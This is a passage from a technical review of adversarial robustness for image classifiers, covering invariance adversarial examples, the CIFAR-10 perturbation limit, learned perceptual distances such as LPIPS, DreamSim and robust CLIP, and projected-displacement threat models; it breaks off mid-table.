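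A smaller radius did not avoid the problem in a further experiment. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network. Training also did harm at changes larger than the training radius, where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended network on changed digits at 0.3 and above.

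The clearest case is a network proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of the test digits under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network returned the original label for 96, in keeping with the guarantee, but agreed with people on only 63. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, close to what guessing among ten digits would give. The proof is correct, but it establishes only that the network's answer stays the same across the ball, and for many of these digits the right answer changes.

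None of this lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set, because MNIST contains only centred, tidy digits and no half-converted ones. A network can therefore succeed with cues that are reliable in MNIST but do not define the digit, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and changing pixel brightness by up to 0.4 barely affects that.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small model. The true label is the sign of a first number, which is always +½ or −½. A second number, always +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in the real world but nearly always matches it in a cleaned-up dataset. A perturbation of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first number but not of the second. So a classifier that uses only the second number has almost perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, even though an attacker can change the true label with any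 perturbation above 0.5. On this account, adversarial training at a large radius steers a network towards the wrong cue because that cue is more stable.

If that is right, making the wrong cues less reliable should help. When the researchers rotated and shifted the training digits before perturbing them, the resulting networks agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still agreed less often than the undefended network.

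It was unclear in 2020 how far this applies beyond handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they used it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness at sizeable radii. They predicted that the same trade-off would appear elsewhere once other networks became robust enough. They had some hints from photographs. A pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Some researchers were trying to make CIFAR-10 networks robust at 32/255, a size large enough to blend one class into another. But both sizes are well above the standard limits of 4/255 and 8/255.

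### The standard limit on CIFAR-10

Four years later, a much more robust network made it possible to test the standard CIFAR-10 limit itself. In Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the starting point was the question of why robust accuracy at 8/255 had barely passed 70% after a decade of work. The researchers trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic training images it has the form

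L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of adjustable weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. When the researchers converted this remaining loss into accuracy, they got a plateau near 90%. By their estimate, a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to get there, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

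The best network they trained reached 73.71% accuracy on AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label those attacked images, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the class the benchmark scored them against.

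| | All images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimate for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human accuracy of 90.46% is an estimate, because nobody labelled all 10,000 images. The researchers assumed that people would get all 7,371 images that the network got right, and added the average number that the three raters got right among the other 2,629. That average works out to about 1,675, or 64%. GPT-4 got 44% right.

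The 8/255 limit is meant to preserve the true label, but for about 7% of the test images the label seems to change, or at least nobody can be sure that it stays the same. In this sense the standard radius is too large.

About 39% of the invalid images, or some 280, were what Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive. The network and most of the people gave the same answer, for example because the attack had drawn a recognisable animal of another kind, but the benchmark counted the network's answer as an error. The network followed the change, so these images do not show excessive invariance. But a network that scored better on them would be excessively invariant, and adversarial training pushes networks in that direction whenever it produces such images. The researchers found preliminary signs that it does produce them.

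However, the gap between the network and people is about 17 percentage points with or without the invalid images. These images help explain why a perfect score is unattainable, but most of the gap between 73.71% and human performance comes from the network's oversensitivity on images that people can still recognise.

The human estimate comes from only three raters, all members of the research team. They knew the ten classes and had presumably looked at many attacked images before, so untrained viewers might do worse. The raters also made mistakes on the unaltered photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If that means percentage points, the raters got about 89% of the unaltered versions right, and about three of the nine and a half points by which the human estimate falls short of 100% are not due to the attack.

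The attack also targeted the network rather than people. The study didn't examine the 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, so those images may have unsafe perturbations that nobody looked for. An attacker who tried to fool people within the same ball could probably push human accuracy below 90.46%, and the researchers warn that their figure doesn't measure human accuracy under such an attack. Attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the same study with a less robust network would probably have found fewer invalid images, even though the ball would have been the same.

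The close match between the predicted plateau and the 90.46% is suggestive at best, because the plateau is extrapolated far beyond any network yet trained and the 90.46% would change with different raters or a different network. The more modest finding, that some perturbations within 8/255 change or destroy what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, does not depend on the match. Defenders of the fixed ball can accept this finding and still hold that small radii are useful.

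Networks have not come closer to the plateau since. In April 2026 the public leaderboard RobustBench still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a modified version of the same network, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%. None of the 98 robust models in Bunzel's comparison for this test is newer than 2024. The record had risen quickly before then, from 44.04% for the 2018 entry by Mądry and colleagues. A leaderboard shows only what people submit, so the standstill may reflect a loss of interest as much as a technical barrier.

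### When the picture dissolves and the answer stays

All the images so far lay inside the ball that the network was supposed to withstand. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looks far outside it. Borji reverses both conditions of an ordinary attack, the small change and the new answer, and looks for an altered image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε_l and f(x′) = y,

where ε_l is now a minimum length for the change. A program repeatedly adjusts the picture to make the network more confident in the original label. Whenever the picture comes within ε_l of the original, the program pushes it back out. By a length of 16 on CIFAR-10, the object has dissolved into coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label every time, with almost complete confidence.

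To check that the object had become unrecognisable, Borji mostly used a second network, VGG-11, as a stand-in for human viewers. VGG-11 had a different structure and played no part in making the images. Its accuracy fell from 93% on the originals to 48.5% at length 16. The accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, fell to 24%. In a small pilot, five people also labelled images, with the option to answer "cannot tell".

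| Length of the change (ℓ2) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People | 85% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |

The last human figure comes from only 12 judgements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 25%. Still, the drop from 85% is so steep that testing more participants is unlikely to reverse it. The pilot also suggests that using VGG-11 in place of people overestimates human recognition, since it could still name almost half of the pictures when people could name almost none.

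The people mostly chose "cannot tell" for the largest changes, in 83% of cases at length 16. Such pictures would not be invariance adversarial examples, because Tramèr and colleagues' definition requires a new class. The network fails by remaining highly confident when there is nothing left to recognise. A standard classifier has no "cannot tell" option, but it could lower its confidence.

Adversarial training did not help. Borji's attack on a network with 45% robust accuracy succeeded every time when the changes were largest. Across the defences tested on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy had almost no correlation with resistance to the reversed attack.

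This is expected, because adversarial training does not directly constrain the network's answers more than ε away from a training image. The region it covers is tiny. With a limit of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can vary over an interval about 0.063 wide, so one ball fills at most 0.063³⁰⁷² of the space of possible CIFAR-10 images, which is less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰. The 500 million training samples that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network barely change this. In ℓ2 terms, no perturbation within 8/255 is longer than 1.74, while people in Borji's pilot began to struggle at about 5.

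To measure how networks classify the rest of the space, Salvatore and colleagues repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images of one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Among the 18 networks they compared, the more robust ones had smaller regions of confident answers, but even the most robust network's regions were vastly larger than any human category. Borji's program can therefore move far from a photograph without changing the network's label.

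Enlarging the ball would not fix this either. The shifted or rotated dog that Sharif and colleagues described is at an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83 from the original, about as far as Borji's coloured noise. A ball large enough to include the rotated dog would also include much of that noise, and adversarial training over that ball would reward the network for classifying both as "dog".

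## Learned measures of perceptual distance

A more useful distance would put the rotated dog near the original photograph and the coloured noise far from it. Researchers have tried to build one by running two pictures through a neural network and comparing their activations instead of their pixels. Activations are the numbers each layer of the network computes from a picture, and they measure how strongly certain patterns are present. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, later ones to larger parts of objects.

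### LPIPS and DreamSim

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built the best-known distance of this kind, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). At every position in a layer, the network has one activation per channel, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern. LPIPS scales this list of activations to length 1, does the same for the second picture, and adds up the weighted squared differences:

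d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗᵢⱼ − ŷ₀ₗᵢⱼ) ‖₂²

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled activations of the two pictures at layer l and position (i, j). Dividing by the layer's height Hₗ and width Wₗ turns the inner sum into an average over positions. The list wₗ holds one weight per channel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose one position has two channels, with activations (3, 4) in one picture and (6, 8) in the other. Both scale to (0.6, 0.8), so the position adds nothing to the distance, because only the ratio between the channels matters. If the second picture has (4, 3) instead, the scaled difference is (−0.2, 0.2). This adds 0.08 to the distance when both weights are 1, and 0.05 when the second channel's weight is 0.5.

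Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to 484,000 human judgements of image patches measuring 64 by 64 pixels. For each judgement, a person saw an original patch and two distorted versions, which might be blurred, noisy, shifted or recoloured, and chose the version closer to the original. A small second network predicts this choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. For the VGG network, training fits 1,472 weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

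The fitted weights matter less than the network. People agree with one another on these patches 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The ℓ2 norm scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. The classifier AlexNet, without any fitted weights, scored 68.9%, which closes about half the gap between ℓ2 and people. On the outputs of real image-processing programs, fitting the weights added between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the whole network to fit the human judgements, it did better on distortions like those in training but worse on the outputs of real programs.

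Features that are good for recognising objects are also good for predicting perceptual similarity, but only up to a point. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), an earlier study found that more accurate classifiers can produce worse perceptual distances on image patches. Ignoring differences that people can see, such as the exact position of a dog's ear, can help a classifier. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) similarly argues that people may notice some of the spatial and textural differences that LPIPS disregards.

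LPIPS compares small patches, so it captures texture and colour better than layout or pose. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) addresses these larger differences. Fu and colleagues used an image generator to make 20,000 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations that might differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or number of objects, and asked people which variation was more similar to the reference. They then adjusted large pretrained networks, including CLIP, to predict the answers. The resulting distance, also called DreamSim, matched people on 96.16% of triplets. This score is not comparable with the much lower scores on the LPIPS patches, because Fu and colleagues kept only triplets on which people agreed.

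DreamSim relies heavily on foreground objects, which suits image search. But a threat model based on it would concern whether two pictures look broadly alike, a looser standard than whether people can detect a change.

### Training against changes that look small

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi use LPIPS to replace the norm ball. They define the true perceptual threat model using d*(x, x̃), which is how different two images look to people, and ε*, the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The model contains every altered image x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*, and the threshold may vary from image to image. Since nobody can compute d*, they substitute a network distance d and a fixed limit ε, and call the result the neural perceptual threat model.

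The distance d is the square root of the LPIPS formula with every weight set to 1. It therefore uses no human judgements of similarity, and people only check it afterwards. The activations can come from a separate network, usually AlexNet, or from the classifier under attack.

The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(x̃), y) subject to d(x, x̃) ≤ ε,

where L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The strongest attack in the paper, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack or LPA, turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

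L(f(x̃), y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the distance limit and grows with the excess distance outside it. The program starts with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 and takes a set number of gradient ascent steps. If the picture ends up outside the limit, the program multiplies λ by ten and tries again, for up to five rounds. It then pulls any picture that is still outside back within the limit.

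Five rounds per image would make training very slow, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a faster version, Fast-LPA. It makes one pass, during which λ grows from 1 to 10, and skips the final step of pulling the image back inside the stated limit, so some training images lie beyond it. Perceptual adversarial training keeps the usual structure of a minimisation around a maximisation and uses Fast-LPA for the maximisation.

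To compare the distance with human judgement, the researchers showed online participants an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each, with about 1,000 judgements per combination. (The paper gives a total of 14,000 judgements and the slides 21,000, which better matches 21 combinations of about 1,000.) Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so that is roughly the lowest rate to expect for attacked pairs.

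Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Plain ℓ2 also correlated strongly, at 0.88, according to the slides for *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. LPIPS did much worse at ranking individual pictures in SCOOTER.

The training results are the stronger evidence. The table gives results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the JPEG attack alters the picture's frequency content. The second-to-last column counts only images the classifier gets right under all five ordinary attacks.

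| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 ball | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS limit | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Without training on any of the five attacks, the perceptually trained network withstood all five on 32.5% of images, well over twice the share for the ℓ2-trained network. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the spatial and recolouring attacks. The perceptually trained network was slightly less accurate than the ℓ2-trained network on the ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, and about ten percentage points less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained network on attacks within the ℓ∞ ball.

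Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The best perceptually trained network classified 27.8% of images correctly under four attacks together, compared with 1.0% for ℓ∞ training and 4.0% for ℓ2 training. Training on all four attacks reached 21.4% and took about four times as long. But on the standard benchmark, ℓ∞ attacks limited to 8/255, the perceptually trained network scored 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary ℓ∞ training.

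Laidlaw and colleagues explain the breadth by measuring how far each attack moves a picture. A norm ball that covered all the attacks would have to be huge, but the attacks' LPIPS distances are close enough for one moderate limit to cover them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* later improved the method by also penalising the network for how far the training attack can move its features.

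### The distance is also a network

The last column of the table shows that the perceptually trained network has only 2.4% accuracy against LPA. LPA searches for pictures that count as close under LPIPS, the same kind of distance used in training. Part of the explanation is which network's activations define "close". With limits chosen to be about equally strict, the same classifier got 39.6% of images right when distance was measured with its own activations and 4.2% when it was measured with AlexNet's. With a different method of pulling pictures back inside the limit, the figures were 53.8% and 2.4%.

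A change that confuses a classifier usually moves its activations a long way, so a distance computed from those activations is large and the change is excluded from the test. The classifier therefore partly determines which changes it is tested on. Computing the distance from a separate network avoids this problem, but that distance is not guaranteed to match human perception.

The geometry of the allowed set causes further trouble. A norm ball is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside. Pulling a stray picture back to the nearest point is also easy. The set of pictures within a given LPIPS distance has no such regular shape, and finding its nearest point exactly is impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations. One shrinks the whole perturbation until the distance falls to ε, and the other follows the slope of the distance back to the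 limit. For one attack using AlexNet's distance, the first method gave a robust accuracy of 45.2% and the second 28.7%, for the same classifier and the same ε. (The convex alternative of Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoids this particular problem.)

Approximation also affects training. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the missing final step to Fast-LPA on CIFAR-10, accuracy under all four attacks dropped from 21.9% to 5.8%. They suspected that overshooting the limit had had the same effect as setting a larger one. Consistent with this, training without the final step at a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gave a similar accuracy of 4.9%. The method's success therefore depends a good deal on a limit that the training does not strictly enforce.

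More fundamentally, an attacker can target the distance itself. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) made invisible changes to one of two pictures that reversed a metric's ranking of which was closer to a reference picture. A distance with such errors can exclude invisible changes from the allowed set or include obvious ones, as a badly chosen radius can.

### Three attempts at a robust distance

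Several groups have responded by making the distance itself robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) adversarially trains LPIPS on perturbed versions of the same human-judged patches.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much a perturbation can change its perceptual distances. It uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input does. As a simplified example, suppose the metric is the plain distance between outputs, and picture A is 0.4 from the reference while picture B is 0.9. If an attacker shifts the reference by an ℓ2 length of less than 0.25, each distance changes by less than 0.25, so A is still closer. This holds for every perturbation below that length, including ones that no existing attack would find. To get useful features, the researchers trained the network to imitate DreamSim.

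*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most successful response so far. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet images perturbed by up to 4/255. One version was trained to keep a perturbed image's features close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image, and another to classify perturbed images correctly. They then measured the distance between two images as the angle between their feature vectors.

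They also tested the rival metrics on the DreamSim triplets. Their attack changes the reference picture so that the metric scores the variation people rejected as closer to it. The robust CLIP rows below use the version trained to keep the predicted class correct.

| Metric | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
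| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on human choices | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Under attack, DreamSim goes from near-perfect accuracy to being almost always wrong. R-LPIPS and LipSim do better, but only LipSim under the ℓ2 attack beats the 50% expected from random guessing. Robust CLIP keeps most of its accuracy, including under an ℓ2 attack it was not trained on.

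The first column shows a surprising gain on unattacked triplets. Ordinary CLIP with the same architecture scored 87.2%, and adversarial training raised agreement with human judgement by about five points, even though it usually reduces accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial training suppresses features that are meaningless to people, which would explain the gain.

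The results are much less encouraging on the LPIPS patches, where the tuned robust CLIP agreed with people 74.7% of the time without an attack, but only 29.2% under the ℓ∞ attack and 20.0% under the ℓ2 attack. People often disagree about these patches, so many of the pairs are probably near-ties that a small perturbation can reverse. Still, a threat model of invisible changes has to measure subtle distortions, and the best robust metric fails on them more often than not under attack.

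The researchers also tested the models on a practical task, detecting pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection of 1,500. An attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 cut DreamSim's detection rate from 95.6% to 5.4%. The rate for the other robust CLIP version, which preserves the original features, fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. The attacker did not know which pictures were in the collection, so one who did might lower the rates further.

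*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds its distance from the features of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, on the grounds that these features follow human judgements of similarity more closely and are harder to manipulate. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) protects perceptual hashes without retraining the network that makes them. Services use these short codes to recognise copies of known images.

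### Whether the replies escape the circle

You need a distance measure that attackers cannot exploit before you can claim that a classifier withstands every change people cannot see. But building one requires you to specify which changes it must withstand, which is the question the measure was supposed to answer.

All of these defences use a norm ball to limit the changes that the learned distance must withstand, even though that distance was supposed to replace such balls. R-LPIPS and robust CLIP were trained against ℓp-bounded changes, and the guarantees in LipSim and *Double Down on Defense* each cover an ℓ2 ball.

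The norm ball is easier to justify for training a distance than for defining robustness. A definition has to include the changes that matter and exclude the rest, while training only needs changes that leave similarity roughly alone, which a small ball provides reasonably well. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called 11% of pairs different after an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, not far above the 4.1% for identical pairs. Robust CLIP's improved agreement with people on clean triplets suggests that training with the small ball also helps the network judge larger differences. The circularity is therefore weaker than it first appears, at least for a distance that people then check on pictures outside the ball.

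That check has mostly covered small changes to an image. The attacks in the table test whether such a change can distort the distance, but not whether a large, obvious change can leave it near zero, as Borji's coloured noise left the classifier's answer intact. Croce and colleagues provide some evidence on large changes from a different experiment. They started from a plain grey picture and adjusted it until its features matched those of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result was noise, so the distance between that noise and the photograph is near zero. With robust CLIP the result showed recognisable content from the photograph. This is an improvement, but a picture with the right content can still look different from the original, and a few reconstructions do not establish a limit on how different.

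The guarantees do not help with this second failure. A Lipschitz network limits how fast the distance can grow as the pixels change, but sets no minimum rate. A network that gave every picture the same output would satisfy the Lipschitz condition, even though all its distances would be zero.

Human viewers are the only check on a learned distance that does not depend on another computed distance, and their judgments can change with the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues ran two attacks with the same AlexNet distance and the same limit of 0.5. People called 9% of pairs different after the weaker attack and 27% after the stronger one, LPA. The weaker attack may have stayed further below the limit, but a stronger attack may also find images where the distance and human vision disagree. A limit that people have approved for one attack therefore needs to be checked again when a stronger attack is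 developed.

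## Weighting directions and image regions by their effect on the label

Learned distances are meant to measure how different two pictures look, but a classifier only needs to change its answer when the class changes. Some researchers therefore weight each change to an image by its effect on the label instead of measuring similarity. The simplest schemes use the same weights for every input, and later ones recalculate them for each image.

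### One set of weights for every input

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the norm ball with the set

‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix of weights. In the simplest case Ω holds one weight per input value, and value i can change by at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8 steps, a weight of 1 allows 8 steps and a weight of 4 allows only 2. A full matrix can also link values. If two values usually rise together in the data, it can allow a large change to both of them but only a small change to one alone.

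Erdemir and colleagues tested this on malware, loan applications and Twitter spam, where each input value always represents the same thing, such as an applicant's savings. They could also rule out changes that would break the malware. On malicious PDF files, an ordinary network withstood 11.1% of attacks, a network trained with a uniform ball withstood 87.4%, and one trained with a weighted ball withstood 92.9%.

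A fixed matrix works less well for photographs, because the same pixel may show a ship's hull in one picture and sky in the next. The matrix can still weight the centre more than the edges, or coarse detail more than fine detail, so it could encode the contrast sensitivity function. It cannot encode masking, which depends on the texture already in the picture. Like the plain norms, a weighted norm gives δ and −δ the same size, so drawing a stroke on a blank patch and darkening the patch by the same amount are equally large changes under it.

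### A radius or a budget map for each image

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) keeps the norm ball but gives each training image its own radius. In one example, the 8/255 ball around a CIFAR-10 bird contains pictures of a deer. Ideally, each radius would be as large as possible without including another class. That radius is unknown, so the training procedure estimates it from the network's mistakes. On each pass through the data, it attacks the image at a radius slightly larger than the current one. If the network's answer doesn't change, the radius grows. If the network fails at both the larger radius and the current one, the radius shrinks.

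The resulting networks were more accurate on unaltered images, with mixed effects on robustness. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% on unaltered images and from 44.84% to 46.54% under the longest attack at 8/255. An ImageNet network's accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71% on unaltered images but fell from 35.82% to 22.72% under attacks of 16/255.

A successful attack changes the network's answer but may leave the true label unchanged. If the picture still obviously shows a bird, the network needs more training at that radius, but the program reduces the radius instead. Balaji and colleagues found that images with small radii often looked ambiguous, and that a change of 16/255 could visibly turn them into another class. This suggests that the network's answer and the true label often change at about the same radius, although the evidence is a selection of pictures rather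 than a study with human raters. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA, a related method that also sets a radius for each image, was no more robust than standard adversarial training under strong attacks such as AutoAttack.

Even a perfect radius for each image would leave the goldfinch problem unsolved, because the noise and the pineapple have the same length.

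Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, vary the limit on pixel changes within each image. They train a network in the usual way for 20 passes, then compute a map of the regions that most affect its output. From then on, the training attack can change those regions by up to 8/255 and the rest by up to 7/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.58% to 83.42%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 41.63% to 41.74%. They still tested with the uniform ball, so the map changes the training but not the definition of robustness. The map also comes from the network being trained, so if that network relied on the sea to recognise ships, the map would mark the sea as important.

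Both the weighted norms and these maps usually give important features larger limits, so that training covers the places where an attack does the most damage. A threat model meant to exclude unsafe perturbations needs smaller limits on the object than on the background, because changing the object is more likely to change the label. This conflict mostly doesn't arise with malware, because whether a file is malicious depends on what the program does, and its measured features can change a lot without changing the true label. A photograph's label depends on what the picture shows, so a large enough change to the object changes the label.

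*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) lets the whole shape of the region vary with the image. For each image, it searches for the largest region where the network provably keeps its answer, allowing the region to stretch further in some directions than in others. This region describes the network's existing behavior rather than the desired behavior that a threat model has to specify.

### Projected displacement

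Muthukumar and colleagues base their threat model on the true labels. They call a direction u unsafe at image x if moving the image far enough in that direction changes its true label. (A direction is a list of changes, one per input value, scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1.) The threat of a perturbation δ, which they call its projected displacement, is

d*(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g*(x, u).

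⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image in direction u, and g*(x, u) is the distance the image can move in that direction before its label changes. Their ratio is the fraction of the way to a new label that δ covers, and the threat is the largest such fraction. Movement away from another class counts as zero, so δ and −δ can have different threats.

A threat model that uses this measure includes every perturbation with a threat of at most ε. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling is robust at ε = 1. If δ changes the true label, its direction is unsafe and it is longer than the distance to the label change in that direction. Its threat is therefore above 1, so the threat model excludes it. The pineapple is outside the set, and stability no longer conflicts with correct answers. They also prove that any classifier that is not robust at this threshold misclassifies some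 image.

The theorem guarantees that the set contains no unsafe perturbations, but the set may leave out safe ones. Suppose the label changes one unit to the right of x, and δ moves x two units right and two units up, around the other class, to a picture of the original class. This perturbation is safe, but moving two units right gives it a threat of at least 2.

Calculating the exact threat also requires the true label of every picture along every line from x. Someone who had all those labels would already have a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found the same obstacle for aligned distances.

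### Estimating the threat from training images

In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues use training images of other classes to find unsafe directions. The direction from x to such an image x̃ must be unsafe, because following it far enough reaches an image with a different label. They keep k = 50 images per class, choosing the first at random and then repeatedly adding the image least similar to those already chosen. On ImageNet this gives 999 × 50 = 49,950 directions for each image x.

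The distance at which the label changes is still unknown, so they set it to β = 1/2 of the distance to x̃. With β = 1, a perturbation that went 99% of the way to the other photograph would have a threat of only 0.99 and would be allowed. The choice of one half is a rule of thumb. With it, the estimated threat is

d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all stored x̃ of other classes, of 2 × max(⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩, 0) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂².

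An image with just two values is a point on a plane. If x is at the origin and the only stored image of another class is one unit to the right, the label is assumed to change 0.5 units from x, halfway between the two.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 right | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| 0.4 up | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 left | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 right and 0.4 up | 0.57 | 0.8 |

At a threshold of 1, an attacker can move up to 0.5 units to the right and any distance up, down or left. A second stored image, two units up, would limit upward movement to one unit. The allowed set would then be everything left of a vertical line and below a horizontal one.

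Every stored image adds one such flat boundary. The set that remains is convex, because cutting a space with flat boundaries never leaves a dent or a hole. Doubling a perturbation also doubles its threat, so a program can bring a perturbation with a threat of 2 down to the limit of 1 by halving it. To find the nearest allowed point instead, it repeatedly moves the perturbation onto whichever boundary it has crossed by the most. (An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), also used training images to define flat-sided regions, in order to prove that a classifier's answers hold within them.)

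The theorem does not apply to the estimate. If the plane also contained an image of another class 0.3 units to the left, and that image was not among the stored ones, the estimated threat of moving there would be zero. The estimate would therefore allow a move that changes the picture's label.

### Adding masks and class similarity

The basic measure counts every pixel. Muthukumar and colleagues also define a masked version, which calculates ⟨δ, u⟩ using only the pixels inside an outline of the object. They get the outline from SAM, a program that separates a picture into objects, by selecting the object at the central pixel. In their example, the mask lowers the threat of a change to the background alone from 1.4 to 0 and raises the threat of a change to the object alone from 0.68 to 1.78.

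The second pair of numbers doesn't fit the published formula. If δ is zero outside the mask, masking doesn't change ⟨δ, u⟩, so both versions should give the same threat. The change may have extended outside the mask, or the program may also have measured the distance to the other photograph only inside the mask, which would shorten that distance and increase the threat.

Another version multiplies the assumed distance to the label change by a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller for more similar classes. A small step from an English foxhound towards an Irish wolfhound therefore has a higher threat than a step of the same size towards a fire truck. In the example on the plane, a weight of 0.25 would raise the threat of the 0.4 step to the right from 0.8 to 3.2. A classifier is then allowed to change its answer after a smaller step between two dog breeds, but it must still resist larger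 steps towards a fire truck.

### The comparison on 150 corruptions

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. They assumed that each corruption kept the label. For unsafe perturbations, they used the difference between two photographs of different classes, which turns the first photograph into the second when added to the first. They then compared the average threat of each corruption with that of the unsafe perturbations.

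Many corruptions were as large as the unsafe perturbations under ℓ∞, so no ℓ∞ limit could separate the two groups. A limit on either projected displacement or DreamSim, the learned distance tuned on human choices, could exclude the unsafe perturbations and keep most of the corruptions. The researchers used cut-offs of 0.5 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for DreamSim and 1 for projected displacement, each about half the average value for unsafe perturbations.

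Their results for one photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at high strength, show where the measures disagree.

| Change to the lionfish | ℓ∞ | DreamSim | Projected displacement | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
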